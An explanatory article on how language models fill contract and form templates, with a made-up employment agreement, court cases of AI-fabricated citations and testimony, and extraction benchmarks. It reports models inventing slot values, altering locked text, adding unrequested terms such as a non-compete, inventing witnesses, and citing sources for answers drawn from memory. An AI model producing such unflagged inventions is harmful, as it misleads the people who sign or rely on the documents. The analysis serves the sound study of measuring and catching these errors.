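# Faithful template filling and free generation by AI in contracts, policies and forms

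## What separates filling a template from writing freely?

Many legal and official documents used by employers, landlords, hospitals and courts start from a template, which has fixed wording and marked places for whatever changes from case to case. A marked place for a value, such as a name or a date, is a slot (on a form, it is usually called a field). Wording that must reach the finished document unchanged is locked text. People now give much of the work of preparing these documents to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the large AI companies are selling tools for it. In October 2026 Microsoft added more than 20 legal skills, including contract drafting, to its Copilot assistant. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counted Microsoft as the fourth AI giant in five months to build legal products.

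Filling a template means putting known values in known places, while writing freely means producing new wording. A language model does both in the same way, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As Raschka explains in *autoregressive text generation*, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, a decoding method picks one using those scores, and the program adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. After the words "starting on", dates tend to score well. If the model's input contains a start date, that date will probably be picked. If it doesn't, another plausible date can be picked. The loop has no step that records where a token came from, so a copied date and a made-up one look the same on the page.

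A citation doesn't prove that a model took its answer from the cited source. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave six fairly small models questions along with passages that contained the answers. They then replaced a value in the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that still gave the original value had taken it from memory. This happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases they could classify, depending on the model. The four models that cited sources reliably attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these remembered answers, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages. A standard automatic check of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of answer.

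It is hard to tell where a text came from by reading it, but anyone who has the source can check whether the text agrees with it. This check is easier for templates than for most writing because so much of the correct output is known in advance.

### How document assembly works

Software filled templates long before language models could. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) dates the tools to the 1980s. HotDocs, one of the longest-lived, first appeared in 1993. LawHelp Interactive, a free American service that runs mostly on HotDocs, has produced over a million document packages in each of the last several years.

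As HotDocs describes the process, a template author first takes an ordinary document and replaces each changeable passage with a variable. The program uses these variables to generate an "interview", a series of on-screen questions. The user's answers go into an answer file, which the program merges with the fixed text.

Templates can also contain conditions. In HotDocs' *Mark Conditional Text*, an example clause giving property to a spouse appears only if the variable ClientIsMarried is true. *What Is Document Assembly* (2026), a bar association paper, gives the example of a commercial lease that includes a personal guarantee only if the tenant is an entity rather than an individual. Template authors can nest conditions, so one template can replace many near-identical files. However, *Knowledge-Based Legal Document Assembly* (2020) faults the logic in HotDocs templates for not supporting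 "non-monotonic" reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, as exceptions to legal rules often do.

A program like this cannot make anything up, because every word in the output comes from the template's author, the user, or a calculation on what they entered. The difference from a language model is clearest when a question goes unanswered. Depending on a setting, HotDocs fills the gap with \*\*\*EmployeeName\*\*\*, [EmployeeName], a row of underscores, three asterisks or nothing. In a form, the field stays empty, according to HotDocs' *Format Unanswered Variables in a Document*. Sending out a contract addressed to [EmployeeName] is an embarrassing mistake, but an easy one to notice.

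Template authors can, however, pre-fill a question with a default value, as Thomson Reuters' *Text Variable* explains for the company's drafting software. A user who clicks past the question may end up with a term that nobody chose for that deal. Still, a person wrote the default beforehand, and anyone can look it up in the template.

The older software handles long passages of prose poorly. Lauritsen and Westermann describe an online questionnaire for people in Washington State who want a court order against domestic violence. Halfway through, the user reaches an empty box for a long account of what happened and gets little help writing it. CLEO (2025), a legal-information body in Ontario, reports that the documents its question-and-answer tool produces can lack narrative flow, and it is exploring generative AI as a remedy.

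A language model could guide the user through that account in their preferred language and then draft it. It can also extract facts from an email thread or a rambling note, which a fixed interview cannot do. Thomson Reuters' *guiding self represented litigants* names plain-language explanation and a quick first draft as further benefits, but warns that AI can omit key steps and that people without legal experience may not notice. Lauritsen and Westermann see language models and assembly software as complements, since producing well-formatted, error-free forms is what language models do worst and assembly software does best.

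### A one-page employment agreement

The made-up example below shows what can go wrong. Its template has five slots in square brackets and one conditional clause. All other text is locked.

> **Employment Agreement**
>
> 1. [employer] employs [employee] as a full-time [job title], starting on [start date].
> 2. The employer pays the employee $[monthly salary] a month.
> 3. Either party may end this agreement with thirty days' written notice.
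> 4. The parties may change this agreement only in a written document they both sign.
> 5. *(Include only if the employee gets training days.)* The employee may take five paid training days a year.

The user supplies this note:

> Agreement for Ines Duarte, please. Calder Printing is hiring her as a press operator at $4,200 a month. She does get the training days.

The template, the note and the user's instructions make up the source, meaning everything the model has to work from. The source contains four of the five values, all except the start date.

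A faithful draft copies the four values, keeps clauses 2 to 4 as they stand apart from the salary, includes clause 5 without its bracketed instruction, and opens like this:

> 1. Calder Printing employs Ines Duarte as a full-time press operator, starting on [START DATE: not in the note, please supply].

A model abstains when it leaves a slot blank, marks it unknown or asks the user instead of guessing. Whether it can abstain depends partly on the software around it. Many systems first collect the values under a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and the values each may take. A schema might require text for the job title, a number for the salary and a date for the start. If it also permits an entry such as "null" for the date, the model can leave the date open. Otherwise the model must supply a date or break the format, and software that forces the output to fit the schema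 (constrained decoding) prevents it from breaking the format.

Now take four bad drafts, each with a single fault.

| In the draft | In the source | Kind of departure |
|---|---|---|
| "starting on 1 March 2027" | No start date | Invented value in a slot |
| "sixty days' written notice" | "thirty days' written notice" | Altered locked text |
| "The employee may not work for a competitor for twelve months after leaving." | No such term | Added term |
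| No clause on training days | Clause 5 applies, because Duarte gets training days | Omitted conditional clause |

All four would read well. The changed notice period is the easiest to catch, since a program can compare locked text character by character. The missing clause is harder for a human reader to catch, because no sentence in the draft is wrong.

Non-compete clauses appear in other employment contracts, which may be why a model would add one here. Lauritsen and Westermann, who saw a model alter locked text in an employment template much like this one, found that it sometimes followed a general idea of what such a document looks like, especially where the instructions didn't cover something. In their sale contracts, the model added an introduction and a signature line that weren't in the instructions. A signature line is harmless, but a year's ban on working for competitors, added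 the same way, could keep Duarte from taking her next job.

### Copying, deriving, embellishing and inventing

Wording that appears nowhere in the source can still be legitimate if it is derived from the source. The name "Ines Duarte" is copied directly, while an annual salary of $50,400 is derived by multiplying the monthly figure by twelve, and "1 March 2027" by reformatting 2027-03-01. HotDocs routinely makes such derivations, updating dates, calculations and verb tenses as the user enters answers. A reasonable test for permitted derivation is whether everyone who applies the rule to the source gets the same result. Reformatting "3/1/27" fails that test unless the local convention is known, because an American will read it as 1 March and a Briton as 3 January.

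Embellishment is looser. In another of Lauritsen and Westermann's tests, a tenant's statement about a water leak included the words "My computer was ruined." The model's letter to the landlord described the computer as essential to the tenant's personal and professional activities, and added that the loss had caused financial damage and significant inconvenience. The two researchers did not count this as a hallucination (the usual word for content that a model makes up), because they reserved the term for entirely new facts and regarded argument as part of drafting. That seems generous. A ruined computer implies some financial loss, but nothing in the tenant's words implies that they used it for work, which could matter in a claim for damages. The professional use is therefore an invention within an otherwise embellished sentence, where invention means content presented as fact, or as an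 agreed term, that the source neither contains nor implies.

People disagree about these boundaries even when they have written definitions. In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had annotators trace sentences back to source documents and label each link as quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference or other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.60 to 0.74 on which source sentences each sentence came from, but only 0.49 to 0.62 on the type of link. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models label their own sentences in a similar way and found them good at quotation but much weaker at inference.

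Inference also produces the hard cases. Suppose the note about Duarte also said, "She's replacing Karl, whose last day is 31 March," and the model wrote "starting on 1 April". It is hard to say whether the model derived that date or invented it.

Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, use the term "circumstantial inference" for details that a model infers from a conversation without direct evidence. In one example, a speaker calls someone named Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as a daughter. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors they found in summaries by two language models, compared with 1% for an older, smaller system. They think these guesses may be reasonable in casual conversation but more serious elsewhere, such as when a model infers diabetes from a doctor's talk of blood sugar.

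*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of standard matters. The team tested model-written medical notes on 100 consultations. An automatic judge that accepted only explicit statements counted 35.2% of the content as hallucinated. One that also accepted reasonable medical inference counted 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The team works for Augnito, which sells clinical-notes software, so it has an interest in the lower number, and it told the lenient judge to treat "hallucinated" as a last resort. Still, the human figure suggests that the strict judge was rejecting a lot of ordinary medical reasoning.

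That leniency doesn't carry over well to contracts. A doctor's note is partly for working out a likely diagnosis, but nobody asked the drafter of Duarte's agreement to work out her start date. She could overlap with Karl for a week, or the job could stand empty for a month. The sensible draft has "[1 April? Inferred from Karl's last day, please confirm]", which keeps the useful guess and takes the user only a few seconds to check.

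### When the invented value is true

Working from the original note, without Karl, the model writes "1 March 2027". Duarte and her new employer had agreed on that date by phone, so it is correct, but the model still invented it because the call wasn't in the source.

The difference is between faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the terms this way, but notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes the two words synonymous. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a summary that calls water odorless is true but unfaithful if the original passage describes water as having a smell. Conversely, if the user typed $4,200 when the parties had agreed on $2,400, a faithful draft is false because it repeats the error.

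Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the distinction formally. Let R be the reference text and c any single claim in the output. Write R ⊨ c if R provides enough evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c if R contradicts it. Then:

- the output is unfaithful if it contains any c for which R ⊭ c, that is, any claim that R doesn't support;
- the output is factually incorrect if it contains any c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific claim that is false.

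A statement can lack support from a source without contradicting it. When R is the source, the sixty-day notice period fails both tests because the template contradicts it, while the lucky start date fails only the faithfulness test. Valjakka and colleagues argue that a strict faithfulness test wrongly penalises true additions, but they were studying general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. They accept that faithfulness is often the right target when the task comes with its own evidence, as template filling does. A user who finds an unflagged date in a finished contract cannot know that it was a lucky guess.

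These definitions fit contracts imperfectly. Both formulas cover only the claims that an output contains, so the draft without the training-days clause passes both. Checking a completed template therefore also means confirming that it contains everything the template requires. Many contract terms also have no existing fact to match. The non-compete clause is neither true nor false when the model writes it, but it may become a term of Duarte's employment if she signs without noticing it.

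## What has gone wrong in real legal and official documents?

The best-known fabrications in legal documents are citations to court cases that don't exist. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan ordered a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* after two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line appeals courts have started quoting to lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Castel penalized the lawyers for more than trusting a chatbot. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they made false and misleading statements to the court, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

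A legal citation is like a small form, with slots for the parties, volume number, page, court and year. A model can fill every slot plausibly even if the case does not exist, so readers have to look up the citation to check that the case is real.

### What the main database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting these cases in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem. His AI Hallucination Cases database had 712 entries in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

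Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing, and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, though Charlotin makes a few exceptions at his discretion. Many of the decisions end in only a warning. In October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. The database leaves out errors that nobody noticed or no judge wrote about, and any document that never came before a court.

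Charlotin labels each error by what went wrong (the material was fabricated, misquoted, misrepresented or out of date) and by what it concerned, such as case law, a legal rule, or the exhibits and submissions in the case itself. Of 50 entries dated 9 to 23 January 2026, all 50 involved case law and 47 involved at least one fabricated case. Only two also involved false accounts of exhibits or submissions.

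The numbers may now be falling. Robert gives Charlotin's count as 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. But the recent figures will probably rise as he finds older decisions, so the fall could be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of those must date from before the fourth quarter.

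Other errors could also persist even if fake cases became less common. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A brief with these faults cites real cases and reads like ordinary legal writing, so a judge has less reason to suspect AI.

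Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right, but we can't calculate a rate from his database, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many false ones went unchallenged.

### Who files them

Most filers in the American cases represent themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford downloaded the database's American entries in October 2025 and found 160 cases with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers or paralegals. A year later, Vaquill AI counted 885 and 587. Both totals had grown about fivefold, while the self-represented share stayed close to 60%.

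The lawyers mostly come from small practices. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* identified 129 firms and government offices across the 114 cases. Half were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 34 of the cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT.

Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of any sample even if they were no more careless than large firms. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size, which nobody has. Her explanation is that overworked lawyers with little support find these tools especially attractive, and that many of them didn't understand that the tools make things up.

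### The Sullivan & Cromwell apology

Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street firm with more than 900 lawyers, had problems with a court filing despite having enough staff and warning. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the Manhattan bankruptcy court for the people winding down Prince Global Holdings, a Cambodian conglomerate. According to Legal Cheek, Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that didn't exist.

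Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, apologised to the judge in a letter dated 18 April. The firm attached a list of roughly 40 corrections covering the motion and several related documents. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'* (2026) mentions wrong page references, wrong volume numbers and quotations that don't appear in the cited cases. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that the firm attributed some of the errors to clerical mistakes rather than AI.

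The firm had two required training modules on AI and a manual telling its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich admitted in the letter that the people preparing the motion hadn't followed the AI policy, and that a separate citation review had also missed the errors. The firm later filed a corrected version, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

A commentator at Above the Law suspects that people edit a draft more lightly when it looks finished. This is a guess about this firm, but it would explain how a second reviewer could miss a quotation that a hostile reader found within days.

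### The witnesses who never testified

The New Mexico case is closer to template filling, because the lawyer gave ChatGPT the material it needed. Stephen Aarons was handling the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence for murder. Aarons told the state's supreme court that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that the resulting brief contained made-up police testimony and a false description of the shooter's clothes.

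The court's order in *State v. Sandoval* lists four "wholly fabricated witnesses", two of them police officers, in a brief by Sandoval's lawyer. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the order also lists three real people whose testimony was invented and two of the court's own earlier decisions that the brief misrepresented. One of the brief's false statements was that Sandoval had threatened a witness, which was invented evidence against the lawyer's own client.

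A poor transcript might explain a garbled name, but it is unlikely to explain four extra witnesses and their testimony. Aarons admitted that he hadn't checked the brief's facts or law before signing it. Internet for Lawyers, a training company, reports in *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper 'Supervision' of Generative AI Output* that the supreme court itself discovered the false testimony.

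In September 2026 the justices held Aarons in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board. They also barred him from appearing before them until any disciplinary proceedings end, struck all the briefs in Sandoval's appeal and gave the case to the public defender. The appeal has to start again with new briefs.

### False text under someone else's name

American trial judges often ask one side to draft the order it wants. In Georgia, prosecutor Deborah Leslie used AI to draft an order denying Hannah Payne a new trial for murder. The judge adopted much of the draft, including citations to invented cases, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026).

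ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that Georgia's supreme court raised the AI errors in a prosecutor's murder case briefs at oral argument. The court then threw out the lower court's order, sent the case back and suspended the prosecutor, Leslie, from practising before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). Contracts carry the same risk because one person often prepares the text and another signs it.

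Even more people handled South Africa's draft national AI policy. Nozulela (2026), in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*, reports that the Cabinet approved it on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and that the government published it for public comment on 10 April. The news site News24 then found that the draft cited works that were fabricated or that the site couldn't verify. According to African Insider, the responsible department acknowledged discrepancies but at first maintained that they didn't affect the policy's substance.

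The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, according to the law firm Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026). Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes him calling AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", so the use of AI is likely but not established.

The department's first defence had some merit, since deleting a false reference need not change any proposal. But the government was asking the public to comment on those proposals, and readers use a reference list to see what evidence supports them. Anyone who looked up the false entries would have found no such sources.

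### Why court filings dominate the record

Charlotin's database is limited to court filings by design, so a false clause in a lease can't enter it unless someone goes to court and the judge discusses AI. Vaquill AI found that contract law was the most common subject among the entries involving American lawyers, with 135 of 587. But those are contract lawsuits in which a lawyer filed false material, not contracts with invented terms, so they don't show how often such terms occur.

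Another reason may be that a court filing has an opponent who benefits from finding its mistakes, while an invented contract term might be discovered only if the parties have a dispute. The incidents partly support this. Boies Schiller Flexner caught Sullivan & Cromwell's errors, and a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

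Courts and journalists check for errors too, not just opponents. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the court found the false authorities in a Delaware case. The supreme courts of Georgia and New Mexico raised the errors in their own cases. Journalists checked South Africa's draft, which had no opposing party. Opponents are not always a dependable check. In Mississippi, lawyers on both sides of a fee dispute filed briefs with AI errors, and the judge disqualified both sets, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.

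In all these cases, it helped that an outsider could see the document and check it against another source. Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, runs a free tool that shows whether a cited case exists. The New Mexico justices could compare the brief with the trial record.

Contracts are harder to check in this way. Most are private, and there is no public record to check a new term against. The other party reads the draft, perhaps with a lawyer, but usually can't see the template and notes used to write it. If a model adds a non-compete clause to Ines Duarte's employment agreement, she will assume that Calder Printing wanted it. Someone at Calder Printing who reads the clause may assume that it was always in the template. An invented term looks like a negotiating position, so people accept it or bargain over it without asking whether anyone meant to propose it.

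If the two sides later went to court over the clause, the judge would see it in a signed agreement, perhaps with nothing to show that a model wrote it. The explanation therefore seems right about contracts, although it overstates the role of opponents. If so, a small number of reported contract cases would be poor evidence that invented terms are rare.

### Which errors a source rule would have prevented

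If the model in each incident had obeyed a rule to state only what the source contains or implies, that would have helped with some errors much more than others.

| Kind of error | Real example | Would the rule have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | The invented cases in *Mata* | Yes, but the brief could then cite only cases that someone had supplied |
| False account of a supplied record | The invented witnesses in New Mexico | Yes |
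| False entry | A wrong volume number in a citation | Yes, if the source had the right number or the model could leave a gap |
| False text already in the source | The Georgia judge's order | No |

The New Mexico brief is the clearest case for the rule. An appeal is limited to the facts in the trial record, so a summary of the testimony shouldn't include a witness who isn't in that record. Most slots in a form should likewise contain only values that have a basis in the supplied documents.

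The rule has a drawback when applied to false authority. Lawyers often turn to these tools because they don't yet have the cases they need, and a model that could use only the lawyer's own notes couldn't help find them. The usual solution is to have software search a legal database and add what it finds to the source. This reduces the danger, but *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) notes that research tools that work this way still hallucinate. In *United States v. Farris*, a criminal appeal, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product sold for legal work, and still filed inaccurate material.

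The false entries in the table are less well documented. Of these incidents, Sullivan & Cromwell's wrong volume numbers are the closest to a bad value in a slot, but people made some of the firm's errors, and the published accounts don't show which numbers came from a model.

The rule doesn't help when the source is wrong. The Georgia judge's order repeated errors from the prosecutor's draft because it copied passages faithfully. Similarly, a model can quote a real case perfectly and still misstate the law if a later court has overturned that case. Hicks recommends checking for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision.

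The rule also can't help if something was made up before drafting began. In an English dispute reported in November 2026, a Crown prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. A perfectly faithful drafting tool would have copied that case into the document.

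### What courts now require

Courts haven't banned AI, but they mostly hold the person who signs a filing responsible for everything in it, whatever software wrote it. Vaquill AI traces this duty to Rule 11, a federal rule on signed filings, and to the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out lawyers' "baseline ethical obligations" when they use AI. The court removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). It also warned that AI tools remain risky even when they come from trusted legal technology companies.

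Some courts have gone further and written specific requirements. UNC Law Library describes a new state court rule under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". That wording fits the problem in *Mata* well, but it doesn't mention testimony. A lawyer could comply with it by checking every case in a brief like Aarons's and still leave the invented witnesses in place. The broader duty to stand behind the whole filing covers them.

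Other courts have avoided blanket rules. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use throughout its region but decided against it. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm. It also fined each lawyer $2,500 and imposed a six-month suspension from practising before it. According to Vaquill AI, which reports both decisions, the Ninth Circuit also told lawyers who discover a mistake in a filing to inform the judge and the other side at once, and to say where the mistake came from.

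Deleting a false citation isn't enough if the claim it supported stays in the document. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers removed fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support, which a federal court in Oregon called a cover-up. Lawyers in that case were ordered to pay about $110,000 in total, the largest amount among the American entries that Vaquill AI examined, where the median was $3,000.

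False citations can harm clients more than the lawyers who file them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Flycatcher*, in which a lawyer kept filing false citations, even in his response to the court's order about the earlier ones. The judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who lost without a decision on the merits.

These court rules apply only to filings, so they don't cover a contract that never reaches a judge. A lawyer who drafts one with AI still has professional duties, but under Formal Opinion 512 the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task.

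## How is faithfulness to the source measured?

Each fault in the bad drafts of Ines Duarte's agreement needs a different check. A program can compare a salary with the figure in the note, but someone has to judge whether a new sentence follows from the note. Slots are generally the easiest to check, locked text is harder, and new prose is the hardest.

### Matching values in slots

The simplest test for a field is exact matching. A person records the right answer for each field in advance (the "gold" value), and a program checks whether the model's entry is identical. This suits account numbers, where one wrong digit makes the entry useless. It is too strict for company names, because "Calder Printing Ltd" would be marked wrong if the gold value were "Calder Printing Limited".

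Fuzzy matching allows small differences and often uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. If that distance is d and the longer string has n characters, the similarity is 1 − d/n. "Ines Duarte" and "Inés Duarte" differ in one character out of 11, which gives 0.91. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models extract data from long documents, sets the pass mark for fuzzy matching at 0.8. Fuzzy matching is a poor choice for dates because "2027-03-07" would pass for "2027-03-01" at that mark, with a similarity of 0.9, and an employee could start work six days late.

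Tolerance matching accepts any number within a margin of the right one. Ferguson and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1% for amounts, which is $4.20 on Duarte's monthly salary but $50,000 on a $50 million loan. Rounding of that size is ordinary in a financial report, but it would be a serious error in the loan contract.

For free text, a second language model can judge whether two entries mean the same thing. Since no single rule suits every field, Ferguson and colleagues specify a rule for each field in the schema.

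Two benchmarks are called *ExtractBench*. Ferguson's team at Contextual AI published the first, and Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) at LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software, published the second a few months later. The LlamaIndex benchmark rewrites dates in a standard format, collapses extra spaces and then requires exact equality almost everywhere. It uses no model as a judge, so the same output always gets the same score. The matching is sometimes too strict, since the number 1000 doesn't match the text "1,000". To reduce unfair failures, the team lists acceptable alternative answers for some fields before scoring begins.

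Both benchmarks test extraction, which is only the first half of filling a template. But a system that extracts the wrong start date will put that date in the contract.

### Scoring the fields that should stay empty

If the source has no answer for a field, the right entry is null. That gives five possible outcomes:

| Does the source have an answer? | The model enters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The right value | Correct |
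| Yes | A different value | Wrong value |
| Yes | Null | Omission |
| No | Null | Correct abstention |
| No | Any value | Invention |

Ferguson and colleagues separate omissions from inventions because an omission loses true information, while an invention passes false information to whoever uses the data next. They also distinguish a field that the model marked null from one that it left out of the output, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat those two the same.

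Suppose a form has ten fields. The source contains the answers to eight of them, and the model gets seven right and one wrong. The other two can't be answered from the source, and the model leaves one null and makes up a value for the other. Eight of the ten entries are correct, so overall accuracy is 80%. But the model made up a value for one of the two unanswerable fields, so its invention rate on those fields is 50%.

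Very different forms can have the same accuracy:

| | Form A (above) | Form B | Form C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable fields: right / wrong / left null | 7 / 1 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 2 |
| Unanswerable fields: left null / invented | 1 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Invention rate | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Omission rate | 0% | 0% | 25% |

For a contract, form C is the best of the three because its four gaps are visible, and a user can fill two of them from the note in a minute. Form B looks finished, but nothing on the page shows which two entries the model made up.

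The main score in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, F1, would be 80% for all three forms. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's entries that are right) with recall (the share of expected entries that the model got right). Under the benchmark's rules, an invention and an omission in a single-value field each lower precision and recall equally. Correct nulls earn credit, so a model gains nothing by guessing when it has recognized that the source gives no value.

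With only two unanswerable fields, filling in one of them changes the invention rate by 50 percentage points, so a useful test needs many fields that should stay blank. The rate also ignores answerable fields, which can contain inventions too. The wrong value in form A could be an invention or a misreading, such as a date that belongs to something else in the note. Comparing it with the gold value shows that it is wrong, but not which kind of error it is.

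### What the two ExtractBenches found

Ferguson and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 documents. Only 4.6% of fields passed, but this does not mean that the models invented the rest, because 103 of the 210 attempts produced no usable output and every field in them counted as a failure. In those attempts, the model returned nothing, broke off early or added a stray comma, or the document was too long for the service to accept. One schema for company financial reports, with 369 fields, made up 84% of all field checks, and no model produced valid output for it.

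In the attempts that produced valid output, 72.9% of fields passed, although these attempts tended to involve the easier documents. The task closest to ordinary contract work was extracting 13 fields from credit agreements of roughly 100 to 200 pages. The four models that could accept such long files got 81% to 87% of those fields right.

The team also tried the providers' structured output modes, which force the output to fit the schema. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, mostly because every provider rejected the schema for résumés as too complex.

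Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 documents in mid-2026 and got much higher scores. LlamaIndex's product came first with an F1 of 95.6%, ahead of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, with 93.6%. LlamaIndex also designed the test, so its win deserves some suspicion, but the data and scoring code are public and competitors can rerun it.

The breakdown by document type is more useful here than the ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but only 27.9% on those over 50. Systems that failed on long documents mostly omitted whole records. On dense forms, full of boxes and labels, the typical failure was making up a value for a blank field. So a low score can mean missing information on one kind of document and false information on another.

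The benchmark also tests whether a system can show where it found each value. The best system scored an F1 of 84.9% for giving the right value and page, but only 46.4% when it had to mark the exact words. A reviewer checking a start date would often have the right page but still have to search it for the date.

### When a value lands in the wrong field

Extraction tests check values in a tidy data file. Filling in an actual form also means putting each value in the right place, and models did this very badly in early tests.

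*FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave models a picture of a blank form and a description of a person, and asked them to place text on the form by giving coordinates. GPT-5 filled an average of 1.2% of fields correctly and Claude 4 filled 4.5%. Claude 4 reached 75.3% when the researchers supplied the coordinates of every field, so most of its original failures came from not finding the field.

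A misplaced entry can look like an invented one. If the model writes Duarte's phone number in the salary field, the phone field is empty and the salary field is wrong, even though the number came from the source. Toles and colleagues describe this as a double error. It is especially likely on forms with many fields, such as their car loan applications, which have almost 89 each.

FormGym also does not score fields that should be empty, because counting easy blanks would inflate the results. This is reasonable for a test of form completion, but a model could fill all of those fields with made-up text without lowering its score.

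*FormFactory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on web forms, which they complete by clicking and typing. It scores the clicks and the values separately, and counts a value as correct if it appears anywhere in the model's output. On short text fields, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.7% of the values right but only 0.9% of the clicks. The separate scores distinguish producing the right value from entering it in the form, but they measure little about whether models invent information. For most of the forms, the researchers chose the correct values first and then had a language model write a description containing them, so the source answers nearly every question and leaves few gaps for a model to fill with invented values.

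Newer models may place text far better than these did, but graders should still check whether a wrong entry's value appears elsewhere in the source before counting the entry as invented.

### Comparing locked text word by word

The template already contains the correct wording for locked text, so a program can compare it with the finished document, as a word processor compares two versions, and list every word that was deleted, inserted or replaced. The program should ignore differences that don't matter, such as line breaks and straight or curly apostrophes. It also needs to work out which conditional clauses belong in this document, or it will report a correctly omitted clause as a deletion.

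One possible score is the share of locked words that a draft keeps in their original order. Duarte's agreement has 50 locked words, counting the title. A draft that changes "thirty" to "sixty" in "thirty days' written notice" keeps 49 of them and scores 98%, although the notice period has doubled. Scoring whole clauses makes the change easier to notice, because altering one of the five clauses lowers the score to 80%.

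Both scores fail to detect added text. If the model inserts the sentence banning Duarte from working for a competitor, all 50 locked words are still there and the draft scores 100%. The program must count inserted words separately, and in this kind of document none are acceptable outside the slots.

The comparison can miss errors in slots because the program has to accept whatever appears in them. A program that treats everything between "starting on" and the full stop as the start date would accept "1 March 2027, subject to a six-month probation period". Checking that the slot contains only a date would catch the added term, but not an invented date.

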